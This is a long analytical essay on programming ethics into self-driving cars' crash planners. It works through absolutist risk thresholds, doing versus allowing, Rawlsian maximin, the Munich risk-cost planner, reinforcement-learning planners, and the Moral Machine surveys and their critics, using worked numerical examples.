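The constraint rᵢ(u) = 0 rules out every real trajectory if taken literally. Even braking in lane might cause a crash with the car behind, and the zeros in the crossing example are actually small numbers. Goodall's *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) points out that a car programmed to follow Asimov's ban on harm literally might not brake before a collision, because braking could give its passengers whiplash.

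*Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Jackson and Smith 2006) argues that uncertainty is a problem for any theory that absolutely forbids a kind of act. Suppose, for example, that a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to stop him is to shoot him. The theory permits killing a deliberate attacker but never an innocent person, and nobody can be sure whether the skier is an attacker or innocent. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach 2018) describes the trilemma that critics see here. Forbidding every risk of breaking the rule would forbid nearly everything, forbidding no such risk would leave the rule with no practical effect, and forbidding only risks above some threshold seems arbitrary.

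At the crossing, the car's choice depends on how much risk it may impose on anyone outside it who was safe. If the limit is below 0.06, the planner can use only A. If the limit is between 0.06 and 0.12, it can also use B, and it does so because B has less expected harm than A. At 0.12 or above, it can use all three options and takes C, as a utilitarian would.

Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, tries to derive a threshold instead of just picking one. He uses stochastic dominance, where one option dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. In his example, you have tickets to a game, but you may have promised, with probability p, to help a friend paint her house. For an absolutist, keeping a promise is worth +∞ and breaking one −∞. If you made no promise, the game is worth 20 and painting 5. The chance of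 an outcome worth at least 20 is then p if you paint and 1 − p if you go to the game. Painting does at least as well at every other level, so it dominates when p is 0.5 or more.

This threshold of 0.5 is not arbitrary, but it is far too high for a car, because it would let the car swerve towards a cyclist with a 49% chance of hitting her. Tarsney concedes that the figure looks too lax for the most serious duties and offers it as a minimum to which other principles could add.

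Lee-Stronach argues that most absolutists can use a version of expected value theory that still prohibits certain trade-offs. A planner could similarly use a lexicographic ordering that first minimises the risk moved onto people who were safe. This ordering needs no threshold and picks A. But real risks almost never tie exactly, so the lower-ranked aims would almost never count. The car would leave the pedestrian with a risk of 0.36 to spare somebody else a risk of 0.0001. The philosopher Michael Huemer, whom Lee-Stronach discusses, extends the objection to all theories with strict priorities. Engineers can avoid this by treating small differences as ties, but they then need a threshold again.

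The best defence of a threshold is probably that it doesn't have to be uniquely right. Nobody can show that 30 mph is a better speed limit for a town than 29, but the town needs some limit, and 90 would clearly be wrong. A public body could set a low limit on moved risk in the same way. The exact number would be a political decision, since the duty alone doesn't supply one.

Thresholds also cause problems when choices come in a series. Jackson and Smith add a second skier and suppose that each skier's probability of being innocent is just under the threshold. The theory permits shooting either one, although the chance that at least one of them is innocent is above the threshold. Similarly, a planner that decides many times a second could let a car drift towards a cyclist in ten steps, each adding a 2% chance of a collision. Each step is below a 5% limit, but together they create a chance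 of about 18%. Tarsney answers that duties apply to each choice separately, which would be dangerous here. Engineers can do better by adding up the risk from every step since the start of the emergency.

### Which trajectory counts as doing nothing?

Many deontologists hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it. This distinction is hard to apply to a self-driving car, because its planner computes braking in lane the same way it computes a swerve. To program a rule against moving danger onto other people, someone must still choose a baseline action against which to compare the alternatives.

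One candidate for the default is the trajectory the planner selected a moment ago. A slight swerve in one planning cycle would then become the default in the next, and going straight would count as the intervention. Another candidate is what would have happened without the car. On that baseline the car also does harm in A, because it hits the pedestrian. Philippa Foot's original trolley case was similar, since the decision-maker was the driver, who had to choose between killing one person and killing five. She thought he should kill the one. If the same holds for the planner, the distinction no longer favours A. Holding the course is no better as a default, because the outcome then depends on the starting lane. Pickering and Burnham's Kantian car hits the barrier only because the barrier is in its lane. If it started in the other lane, it would hit the pedestrians, even with nobody on board.

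The most promising reply is to treat braking in lane as a public default instead of trying to identify which option counts as inaction. Other people can predict that a car will brake in its lane, and the cyclist has chosen her position on that assumption. A car that swerves takes road space she was entitled to rely on, even though software computed both the swerve and the braking. Gerdes and Thornton propose something similar, a duty not to initiate a collision in place of a duty to prevent harm. They add that a car could avoid its own crash in a way that makes one unavoidable for other vehicles, so the duty would have to cover that too. Braking in lane is a less helpful default in a car park or halfway through overtaking, when the car has no lane of its own.

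### Can a cost function intend harm?

The doctrine of double effect holds that people may sometimes cause a harm as a side effect of doing good, even when they may not cause the same harm as a means to that good. This is a common explanation of why someone may turn the trolley but not push the fat man. His body would stop the trolley, whereas the workman on the other track plays no part in saving the five. The doctrine is more permissive than the rule against moving danger. It might allow C if the benefit were large enough, because injuring the cyclist would not be a means of protecting the pedestrian.

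Suppose a car with failing brakes is heading for a group of children. It could steer into a small car and lose enough speed to stop in time, but the small car's driver would be hurt. The car would be using her as a buffer, yet a cost function gives her injury the same number as an equally severe injury that is a side effect. Geisslinger and colleagues list the intention behind an action among the criteria that deontologists may use, but a formula doesn't seem to have intentions.

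The forecasts can, however, distinguish a means from a side effect. Engineers could have the planner delete each endangered person from its model, along with their vehicle, and recalculate what the trajectory achieves. C protects the pedestrian just as well without the cyclist, so the harm to the cyclist is a side effect. The small car is a means, because nothing slows the runaway car if it is deleted, and the children are in danger again. A constraint could exclude trajectories that use someone as a means, and nobody would have to decide whether software has a mind. The test would take extra computing time in an emergency, and it would be only as good as the forecasts.

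The intention might also belong to the people who wrote the software. Millan-Blanquel and colleagues ask whether programming a car to harm someone in certain circumstances is premeditation. They answer that neither the programmer nor the passenger plans an accident or knows its circumstances. This defence is reasonable where a particular victim is concerned, but much weaker for a manufacturer that releases a car after its engineers see in testing that it uses small vehicles as buffers.

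## How can a car share risk fairly among road users?

At the crossing, swerving towards the cyclist (C) has the lowest total expected harm, 0.13, but the cyclist bears 0.12 of it. Swerving left (B) has a total of 0.15 and spreads it over the passenger, the oncoming driver and the pedestrian, none of whom faces a risk above 0.06. Someone who cares about fairness may think the extra 0.02 is worth accepting.

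A contractualist would say this is because the cyclist has a stronger reason to reject C than anyone has to reject B. Philosophers and engineers have turned this idea into several formulas, which sometimes put the car on different paths.

### Making the worst prospect as good as possible

In 2017 the philosopher Derek Leben proposed a crash algorithm based on John Rawls's theory of justice. Rawls asked what rules people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where nobody knows what their place in society will be. He thought they would follow maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. In Leben's version, the people behind the veil do not know whether they will be the passenger or a pedestrian. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben treats moral theories as attempts to solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms, and he wants engineers to work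 on that problem directly instead of imitating human moral psychology.

The algorithm needs an estimate of each person's probability of survival under each manoeuvre. It picks the manoeuvre whose lowest survival probability is highest. If two manoeuvres tie, it compares their next lowest probabilities, and if all of them tie, it chooses at random. The crossing example gives risks instead of survival probabilities, so the worst-off person is the one with the highest risk. That risk is 0.36 in A, 0.06 in B and 0.12 in C, so the car takes B, where it is lowest.

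Maximin looks much less attractive in a case from Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017). A car can brake and hit four pedestrians, leaving each a 0.05 chance of surviving, or swerve into a wall, leaving its one passenger a 0.01 chance. Anyone who escapes the collision has a 0.99 chance. Under maximin the car brakes, because the worst-off person then has a 0.05 chance instead of 0.01. Braking causes an expected 3.81 deaths, compared with 1.03 for swerving. If the 0.05 and 0.01 chances were swapped, the car would swerve. A planner is unlikely to estimate survival to within four percentage points, so a small forecasting error could decide whether one person dies or four.

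The rule for ties needs care too. Suppose the passenger's chance of surviving the wall crash were also 0.05. If the algorithm sets aside every 0.05 at once, only figures of 0.99 remain, and the car in effect chooses at random between protecting one person and protecting four. If it sets them aside one at a time, a method philosophers call leximin, it then compares the second-lowest figures. These are 0.05 for braking and 0.99 for swerving, so the car swerves.

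Leben accepts that hitting the four pedestrians is counterintuitive, but replies that every moral rule has counterintuitive results if people follow it consistently. That is true, but this result is also hard to reconcile with the veil of ignorance. Someone with an equal chance of being any of the five people would have a 24% chance of surviving if the car brakes and a 79% chance if it swerves, so it is hard to see why a self-interested person would choose braking. Rawls had a reason to set such probabilities aside, because he was discussing the basic institutions of a whole society, where people behind the veil cannot estimate their chances as they can in a crash with five people.

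Keeling (2017), in *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, rejects the algorithm partly for a related reason. Rawls's theory distributes goods that people want whatever else they want. Survival is plausibly one of these, but a probability of survival is only a gamble on it. The people behind Leben's veil are therefore choosing between gambles, and Keeling appeals to the standard axioms for making such choices rationally. One of them, continuity, implies that a small enough chance of something terrible can be worth taking for the sake of something better. Most of us take such a chance when we cross a road to get lunch, but someone who considered only the worst possible outcome never could.

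Maximin also favours the rider without a helmet, and Leben likewise answers that these crashes are too rare to change anyone's habits. He would allow engineers to weight survival by the years and quality of life at stake. The car would then need a health score for everyone nearby, perhaps from devices that people carried, and the loss of privacy seems hard to justify for a rule that would apply so seldom.

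### Claims of different strength

In *Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles*, Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2020) also consider people one by one, but they let some count for more than others. In their Ethical Valence Theory, every road user has a claim that the car should not harm them, and the worse their injury would be, the stronger the claim. Each person also has a valence, a rank that reflects how acceptable the public would find it for the car to protect people like them. The car does not add claims together, so many small injuries can't outweigh one serious one.

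A "moral profile" then determines how the car weighs its passengers against people outside it. Under risk-averse altruism, the car protects the person with the highest valence unless this puts its passengers at severe risk. Under threshold egoism, it protects its passengers unless this puts someone with a higher valence at severe risk. A risk is severe if delta-v, the sudden change in speed during the collision, exceeds a fixed threshold, such as 6.94 m/s for a pedestrian or 7.78 m/s for a car occupant in a frontal crash.

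Evans and colleagues work through a case in which a car carrying a child and two adults must hit an oncoming car, a child on foot or a wall. Its choice depends on its speed:

| Speed | Risk-averse altruism | Threshold egoism |
|---|---|---|
| 54 km/h | Hits the child | Hits the wall |
| 27 km/h | Hits the wall | Hits the child |

The altruistic car runs over the child at the higher speed because the wall would be too dangerous for its passengers. This is harsh, but it is what "risk-averse" means here. The egoistic car is harder to defend. It avoids the wall at 27 km/h, when its passengers' expected harm would be 4.86 on the theory's scale, but drives into it at 54 km/h, when the figure is 12.64. This profile checks whether the child's risk is severe without comparing it with the passengers' risk.

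The valences are also contentious. The illustrative ranking puts children on foot first, followed by elderly pedestrians, young and elderly car passengers, other adult pedestrians and finally other adults in cars. It draws on surveys of whom people in Western societies would rather spare. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that Germany's ethics commission on automated driving forbids distinctions by age, and they suggest that a ranking by type of road user might satisfy it. They present the scheme as a "what if" study for regulators and do not recommend particular settings.

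Without ages, the altruistic profile would choose C at the crossing if pedestrians ranked above cyclists, and B if the two ranked equally. This assumes that neither swerve puts the passenger at severe risk. Ranked duties were similarly sensitive to wording. Keeping claims and valences separate is still useful, because a regulator who objected to ranking people could remove the valences and leave the claims, which depend only on how badly each person would be hurt.

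### Five principles in the Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues leave out age and combine five principles in the Munich planner, whose general design appeared earlier. They published the final version in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023. One principle works as a filter, and the other four make up the risk cost.

The filter is a maximum acceptable risk, which separates the top two of the planner's four levels. For example, a car behind a cyclist is not allowed to overtake if the risk would exceed the maximum, since staying behind is a valid alternative. When the car itself could collide with several road users, the planner treats the collisions as independent and combines their risks. Two risks of 0.1 give a combined risk of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19.

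Geisslinger and colleagues compare the maximum acceptable risk to a speed limit, which also sets how much danger a society accepts in exchange for mobility. They do not propose a figure, but they see the current safety of human drivers as a first indication and expect the public to demand much more of self-driving cars.

At the crossing, a maximum of 0.1 would make B the only valid trajectory, because A and C each expose somebody to a higher risk. A could fail earlier if the planner counted its 0.9 probability as a collision in the planned trajectory. The filter can therefore leave only one trajectory before the car compares any costs. To see what the other four principles do, suppose all three trajectories are on the same level.

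For n people, with Rᵢ as the risk to person i and Hᵢ as the harm if that person is hit, the four principles are:

- total risk: T = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₙ) ÷ n
- equality: E = the sum of |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| over every pair of people ÷ the number of pairs
- maximin: M = (the greatest Hᵢ)^γ, where γ is at least 1
- responsibility: D = r₁R₁ + r₂R₂ + … + rₙRₙ, where each r is at least 0 and below 1

The planner picks the trajectory that minimises:

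risk cost = w₁T + w₂E + w₃M − w₁D

T is the utilitarian part, the average risk per person. E is the average difference in risk between two people. Unlike Leben's rule, M depends only on how bad the worst injury would be, not on its probability. Since harm lies between 0 and 1, a larger γ makes M smaller, which partly makes up for leaving out probability. D is a deduction for road users who bear some responsibility for the danger.

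With equal weights of 1, γ at 1 and no responsibility term, the four people at the crossing give these costs:

| Option | Total risk (T) | Equality (E) | Maximin (M) | Risk cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Brake in lane | 0.0900 | 0.1800 | 0.4000 | **0.67** |
| B. Brake and swerve left | 0.0375 | 0.0350 | 0.3000 | **0.37** |
| C. Brake and swerve right | 0.0325 | 0.0617 | 0.6000 | **0.69** |

The car takes B, as it does under Leben's algorithm. C, which a utilitarian would choose, now comes last.

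Equal weights are not a neutral compromise, because in practice they give maximin most of the influence over the car's choice. Between B and C, M differs by 0.3 and T by only 0.005, so the car would choose C only if the weight on T were more than 65 times the other two weights.

This matters most when the worst injury is very unlikely. If C carried a 0.001 chance of hitting the cyclist instead of 0.2, its expected harm would be about 0.011, against 0.15 for B, and almost everyone would want the car to choose C. But M would still be 0.6, so C would score 0.61 and the car would still swerve towards the oncoming driver. Raising γ to 6 corrects this case. The exponent here determines whether the car accepts a 30% chance of one crash to avoid a 0.1% chance of another.

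### How much should the pedestrian's mistake count?

The responsibility term lets the planner take into account that the pedestrian stepped out against the red light. Geisslinger and colleagues recognise three sources of responsibility. The first is breaking traffic rules. The planner calculates the area that each road user could legally reach, and if a possible collision lies outside someone's area, that person bears some responsibility for it. The second is driving a motor vehicle, which carries a little responsibility however the driver behaves, because heavy, fast vehicles create most of the danger on the road. The third is having room to avoid the crash, so in a rear-end collision responsibility falls on the vehicle behind.

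The responsibility formula seems to need a correction. T divides by the number of people but D does not, so with four people, subtracting D as written would reward the car for endangering anyone whose r was above 0.25. Geisslinger and colleagues clearly do not intend this, since they describe an r of 1 as removing a person's risk from the total and always keep r below 1. Dividing D by the number of people as well gives the result they describe.

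If the planner minimises plain expected harm but discounts the pedestrian's risk by r for fault, the total for braking in lane becomes 0.36 × (1 − r). C stays at 0.13 because the pedestrian is safe there, and B falls from 0.15 to 0.12 + 0.03 × (1 − r). Braking in lane has the lowest total once r is above about 0.64, so the car swerves towards the cyclist at an r of 0.6 but stays in its lane and probably hits the pedestrian at 0.7.

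A discount of 0.64 means treating an injury to the cyclist as almost three times as bad as the same injury to the pedestrian, which seems a heavy penalty for crossing on red. The discount leads to the same choice as the duty not to move danger onto people who were safe, but for a different reason. If the pedestrian had been crossing legally and the car's sensors had failed, the duty would still favour braking in lane, but the discount would no longer apply and a car that weighed injuries this way would swerve.

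With all four principles weighted equally, fault can't change the choice. Even with r close to 1, A's cost falls only from 0.67 to 0.58, because equality and maximin don't depend on responsibility. B's cost is still below 0.37.

Fault is also hard for a car to judge. Geisslinger and colleagues distinguish a pedestrian who runs into the road carelessly from one who is running for his life, but the car detects the same movement in both cases. The researchers leave the size of the discount for each kind of rule violation to later work.

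### Testing the Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues compared three planners in 2,000 simulated traffic scenarios from the CommonRoad collection. Some scenarios came from recordings of real traffic, and others were designed to be dangerous. The ethical planner used the fairness principles, the selfish one minimised only the car's own risk, and the standard one ignored risk. Because most risks were close to zero, they focused on the 100 highest for each group of road users.

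Both planners that considered risk made the roads safer for everyone than the standard planner did. The ethical planner substantially lowered the risk to vulnerable road users while keeping the car's own risk close to its level under the selfish planner. Vulnerable road users still faced more risk than people in cars because a crash hurts them more. The result is encouraging because protecting cyclists and pedestrians seems to have added little risk for the passengers.

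The simulated crashes support the ethical planner less clearly than the estimated risks do, because total harm to other road users was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to inaccuracies in the risk model and to the small number of crashes. A more general concern is that the highest risks are the planner's own estimates of the quantity it was minimising, so we would expect them to fall.

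The test also left out much of what makes the planner distinctive. The other road users followed fixed paths and did not react to the car, so the responsibility term had no role and the researchers dropped it. They set the remaining weights equal only as an example. The results therefore show that a planner can trade some of the passengers' safety for other people's, but not whether these are the right principles or weights.

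### Do the principles belong together?

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the Munich planner in the same journal, in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, they argue that some of the principles have lost their original context and directly conflict in certain scenarios.

Both complaints are partly justified. Rawls did not design maximin for splitting risk between two drivers, and the Munich version also omits the probabilities that Leben's keeps. At the crossing, total risk favours C, while equality and maximin favour B. Geisslinger and colleagues expected such disagreement. They hold that no single principle is adequate, as a European Commission expert group had also concluded. Their weighted sum is meant to settle these conflicts.

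The equality principle creates a worse problem than disagreement, because it can make the planner endanger an extra person without helping anybody. Suppose one trajectory gives one person a risk of 0.1 and another person no risk, while a second trajectory gives both a risk of 0.1, and the possible injuries are equally severe. T and E add up to 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15 for the first trajectory and 0.10 + 0 = 0.10 for the second, while M is the same for both. With equal weights, the planner chooses the second trajectory. Philosophers call this levelling down, and it is a standard objection to valuing equality for its own sake.

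Engineers could avoid this by giving extra weight to high risks instead of penalising differences. The simplest way is to square each person's risk before adding. The totals at the crossing would be 0.130 for A, 0.008 for B and 0.015 for C, so the car would still take B, which has the lowest total. Raising anyone's risk would never lower a total, and the car would take C if the chance of hitting the cyclist fell to 0.001. Someone would still have to choose how steeply the weight rises with risk, but that means agreeing on one number instead of several.

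Even a formula without these faults needs a justification that people can accept. Brändle and Schmidt (2021), in *Autonomous Driving and Public Reason*, draw on Rawls's later work, which starts from the fact that reasonable citizens hold incompatible religious and moral views. They conclude that a democracy must base its rules for self-driving cars on commitments that all reasonable citizens share, rather than on any one of these views, and they count Leben's algorithm among the proposals that rest on a single view. Protecting life and limb is surely a shared commitment, but such commitments probably could not settle a figure as specific as γ. According to Hölzer (2025), in *Enter Technico*, Kirchmair and Paulo also look to the public, insisting in a later book that "we the people have to decide" whom cars should save.

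### Risk from the other driver's side

*Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, by Leon Tolksdorf and colleagues, objects that the Munich planner estimates every risk from the car's own point of view. Suppose a self-driving car overtakes a slower vehicle through that vehicle's blind spot and cuts in ahead. The self-driving car has tracked the other vehicle throughout and calculated that the gap is sufficient, but the other driver has not seen it coming and may well brake or swerve in surprise.

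They add that a collision can be far worse for one party than for the other, and that the Munich planner doesn't account for this either. This criticism seems unfair, because the Munich model uses the parties' masses and speeds to calculate the harm to each one separately. The point about what other people can see is new.

Their own planner estimates how uncertain each road user is about the car's next move and includes that uncertainty in the person's risk. The egoistic, altruistic and collective cost functions described earlier differ in whose risk they count. At a T-junction, the altruistic and collective versions wait for an approaching vehicle, while the egoistic version turns in front of it. When two lanes merge, the collective version accelerates into a narrow gap if the other drivers can predict its movements well, and drops back to a larger gap if they can't.

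Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios, running each one seven times to cover three cost functions and three levels of uncertainty. Compared with the egoistic version, the collective version raised the car's own risk cost by 7.45% to 8.71% and lowered the risk cost for each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.28%. The altruistic version did worst overall because it put much more risk on the car without consistently reducing other people's risk far below the level the collective version achieved. On these figures, a car that counts everyone's risk does better than one that ignores the risk to its passengers, and counting everyone is also fairer on an impartial view.

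These percentages describe estimated risk, not crashes or injuries. About 80% of the scenarios were at the same type of T-junction, and the other vehicles again did not react to the car. The researchers set other drivers' uncertainty by hand because models of how people predict a self-driving car are still at an early stage. An error could be especially dangerous if the car treats a driver as having noticed it when they haven't, because it will then take the narrow gap in front of someone who isn't expecting it.

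### Learning to share risk

Risk-sharing formulas can also guide a system that learns to drive. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, trained a planner called EthicAR by reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error to earn rewards. The planner earns rewards for making progress, keeping a steady speed and reaching its destination. It also learns to keep a separate risk score low. That score combines the Munich formulas for total risk, equality and maximin, but leaves out the one for responsibility.

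The planner tries to earn as much reward as possible while keeping its expected cost below a limit. In training, it maximises:

reward − λ × (cost − limit)

The multiplier λ rises while the cost is above the limit, so the penalty for risky driving grows steadily until the planner meets the limit. Dangerous moments were so rare in the data that a planner could learn almost nothing from them, so Li and Okhrin made it revisit the most informative ones more often.

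They trained it on 1,300 scenarios from Waymo's recordings of real traffic and tested it on 75 others. A selfish version counted only the car's own risk, and a standard version, with a simpler training method, had no risk cost. The table gives the average risks:

| Version | Cost limit | Risk to the car | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | none | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
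| Selfish | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Selfish | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Ethical | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Ethical | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

At the strictest limit, the ethical version exposed other people to 82% less risk than the standard version and 28% less than the selfish one. The selfish version also protected others fairly well, presumably because avoiding a crash protects both parties. In one scenario, the standard version tried to squeeze past a cyclist on a two-way road with a queue of oncoming traffic, while the ethical version stayed behind the cyclist. In another, the standard version came within 0.4 seconds of a collision during a left turn, and the risk to others reached 0.7.

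Li and Okhrin suggest that considering other people also makes the car safer. This held at two of the three limits, but at 1.0 the selfish version had the lower risk, 0.025 against 0.031. The same limit may also be stricter for the ethical version because its cost contains more terms, including a maximin term that doesn't account for probability. If so, some of its advantage comes from general caution rather than from considering other people. Individual results also varied widely, and 75 scenarios are too few to detect small differences reliably.

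EthicAR's limit on expected cost is also weaker than the Munich planner's maximum acceptable risk, because it applies to an average rather than to every trajectory. Many low-risk journeys can therefore offset one dangerous manoeuvre. EthicAR's rewards contain moral judgments. The system loses 10 points for hitting another vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, the same penalty as for leaving the road.

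The training method mattered as much as the cost function. Li and Okhrin gave the same ethical cost to a version without the memory component that lets EthicAR take account of earlier moments. At a limit of 0.6, its average risk to others was 0.213, compared with 0.158 for the selfish version of the same system, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the cost functions alone.

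## Can a car learn its ethics from people's judgments?

EthicAR works out its own way of driving, but its designers chose the formula for the risks it should keep low. Other researchers would rather get the values from the public. They ask people what a car should do in a crash, then either turn the answers into rules or train software on them.

### Forty million decisions

The best-known attempt is the Moral Machine, a website that a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened in June 2016. The group included the researchers behind *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, the surveys on who would buy a utilitarian car. Visitors see a self-driving car that will kill somebody whether it stays on course or swerves, and they click on the outcome they prefer. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries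 and territories.

A session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other twelve test the influence of species, number, age, gender, fitness and social status, with two dilemmas for each. The software also varies at random whether one group is inside the car, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and who dies if the car stays on course. Because so many things vary at once, the researchers could estimate how much each one matters on average across all the others. They express this as a difference in probability. For age, it is the probability that visitors spare young characters minus the probability that they spare old ones. Paulo and colleagues list all nine differences:

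| Preference | Difference in probability of being spared |
|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 |
| Young over old | 0.49 |
| People crossing legally over jaywalkers | 0.35 |
| Higher social status over lower | 0.35 |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 |
| Women over men | 0.12 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 |
| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 |

A difference of 0.49 means that visitors spared the younger group about three times in four, so even this strong preference was far from unanimous. The difference of 0.06 for staying on course means a split of about 53 to 47. Whether the car redirects a danger matters a great deal to many deontologists, but it made little difference to these visitors.

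Awad and colleagues then compared the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents and found three clusters. The Western cluster contains North America and many European countries, and the Eastern one includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern one consists of Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. People in the Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing humans over pets. Some of the variation is correlated with social conditions. For instance, people in more unequal countries distinguished more between high-status and low-status characters, and people in poorer countries with weaker institutions were more forgiving of jaywalkers.

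Hölzer, who works on the ethics of automated driving at Mercedes-Benz, asks whether manufacturers would therefore need a different version for each country. Spain is in the Western cluster and France in the Southern one, so a car that followed local preferences would have to switch from one set to the other when it crossed the border.

The website's visitors chose to take part, and Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies want. The dilemmas also assume that the car knows who everyone is and who will die. Hölzer points out that current systems can't reliably detect age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people in front of them. These systems can still treat groups unequally by accident, because children are smaller and therefore harder to detect. A car with no rule about age might protect children less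 well than adults, even though most visitors wanted it to save children.

### What if people would rather not choose?

The Moral Machine gives players no way to say that age or status should make no difference. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, suspected that this had distorted the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how engineers should program cars, with a separate question for each characteristic. One randomly chosen group had to choose, for example, between killing men to save women and killing women to save men. The other group could also choose to treat the lives of both equally.

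The option to treat people equally changed the results. When people had to choose, 87.7% would save women over men, but 97.9% of those who could choose equal treatment did so. Hölzer reports that the share who would save the higher-status person was 79.7% without the option and 12.7% with it. Bigman and Gray argue that if the website had made people choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not show that the public wants racist cars.

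The Moral Machine team replied in the same journal with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020). They pointed out that the survey's first two options mention killing and the third does not, which makes the third attractive merely because of its wording. They say the third option could just as accurately be worded as a car that "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people".

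They also had their own unpublished data. After a session, visitors could adjust nine sliders to show how much each characteristic should matter, with the midpoint meaning equal treatment. Among the 585,531 people who moved at least one slider, the preferences for saving humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally all stayed strong. Social status was the one clear exception. Visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas, but their most common slider setting was equal treatment.

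This support is weaker than you would expect from the sample size, because each slider started at a position based on the visitor's earlier choices. Paulo and colleagues suspect that people were reluctant to contradict themselves. The two methods do agree on social status, though, so there is little reason to think the public wants cars to favour doctors over homeless people.

Bigman and Gray had already tried a less appealing wording of the third option in a second survey, of 843 Americans. The new wording was that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still chose this option for gender, fitness and status, but 53.1% preferred to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it.

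The results on saving the greater number are disputed. In *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, Paulo and Kirchmair (2025) cite 81.6% in favour of saving as many lives as possible and 17.9% in favour of equal treatment, and they treat this as perhaps their book's most important finding. Hölzer thinks they swapped the two figures. If he were right, the public would have rejected saving as many lives as possible, which is the most widely accepted principle in the field.

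Hölzer is probably mistaken. Paulo and colleagues report that, in the supplementary tables, 39.7% of respondents chose equal treatment on this question in the first survey and 17.9% in the second. Paulo and Kirchmair also co-wrote that report, so supporting evidence from others matters. Awad and colleagues compared the same tables and found that the new wording lowered the share of equality answers by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. A fall from 39.7% to 17.9% fits that range, whereas Hölzer's reading requires a rise of 42 points. Bigman and Gray also describe lawfulness as the only substantial departure from their first survey, which would be strange if the majority had switched sides on numbers.

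### Equal treatment still needs a rule

How a car should treat people "equally" is unclear. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that people mainly want impartiality, meaning that personal characteristics should not influence the decision. This does not determine whom the car should hit. If it must hit either a man or a woman, it would be impartial to stay on course, pick at random, or alternate between men and women from one crash to the next.

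They tested these rules on 102 people, each of whom answered nine versions of a dilemma about gender, status or age. Participants chose the impartial option 68% of the time. They chose it 76% of the time when it meant staying on course, 67% when it meant a random choice, and 61% when it meant alternating. Staying on course was surprisingly popular, given that it hardly affected people's choices in the Moral Machine. Perhaps people have no strong view about swerving itself, but like a rule that saves them from picking a victim.

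Only 41% of the answers were impartial about age. Together with the earlier surveys, this gives four different results for what looks like one question:

| Alternative to choosing between young and old | Save the young | Treat both alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | not available |
| "Treat the lives … equally" | 22.2% | 77.3% |
| Decide whom to kill without considering personal features | 38.8% | 61.1% |
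| Stay on course, choose at random or alternate | 58.8% | 41.2% |

The surveys used different people, and the last was small, but differences this large probably come mostly from the wording. Support for equal treatment was lower in the surveys that described more clearly what the car would do. Anyone who wants to program the public's view on age would first have to decide which survey asked the right question.

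At the crossing, impartiality does not rule out any of the three options, since none depends on who the people are. Adding a preference for inaction favours braking in the lane (A), if braking counts as inaction. A rule to minimise expected harm would instead select the swerve towards the cyclist (C). Choosing at random among the three would give an average expected harm of 0.21, which is worse than either swerve.

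### Training a car on two people's preferences

Engineers can train software directly on people's judgments instead of turning survey results into rules. *The Ethical Decision Head* (Mbrice, Ali and colleagues, 2026) does this with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which AI companies use to make chatbots give answers people like. The software would take over from the ordinary planner only when braking could not prevent a collision, and would then choose to maintain course, swerve left or swerve right.

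They first wrote 200 crash scenarios and described each one with 40 numbers, such as the car's speed, its number of passengers and the number of pedestrians in each direction. They used 160 scenarios for training and kept 40 for testing. They used written rules to determine the "correct" answers. The utilitarian answer was the option with the fewest pedestrian casualties, which was to maintain course in 60 scenarios, swerve left in 100 and swerve right in 40. The "Kantian" answer was always to maintain course.

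The human feedback came from two people at a college who had never studied these moral theories. They looked at pairs of trajectories and said which was more ethically appropriate. From these comparisons, the researchers trained a reward model, a network that gives every action in every scenario a score R. The model assumes that

probability of preferring trajectory A to trajectory B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(R(B) − R(A)))

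If the two scores are equal, the probability is 0.5, and if A's score is one point higher, it is about 0.73. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible.

Finally, the researchers trained the decision software itself. It tried actions in the scenarios two million times and gradually favoured those with a higher reward. The reward weighted the learned score at 0.7 and a fixed set of safety constraints at 0.3. In a comparison run, the researchers removed the human feedback and used only a reward they wrote themselves.

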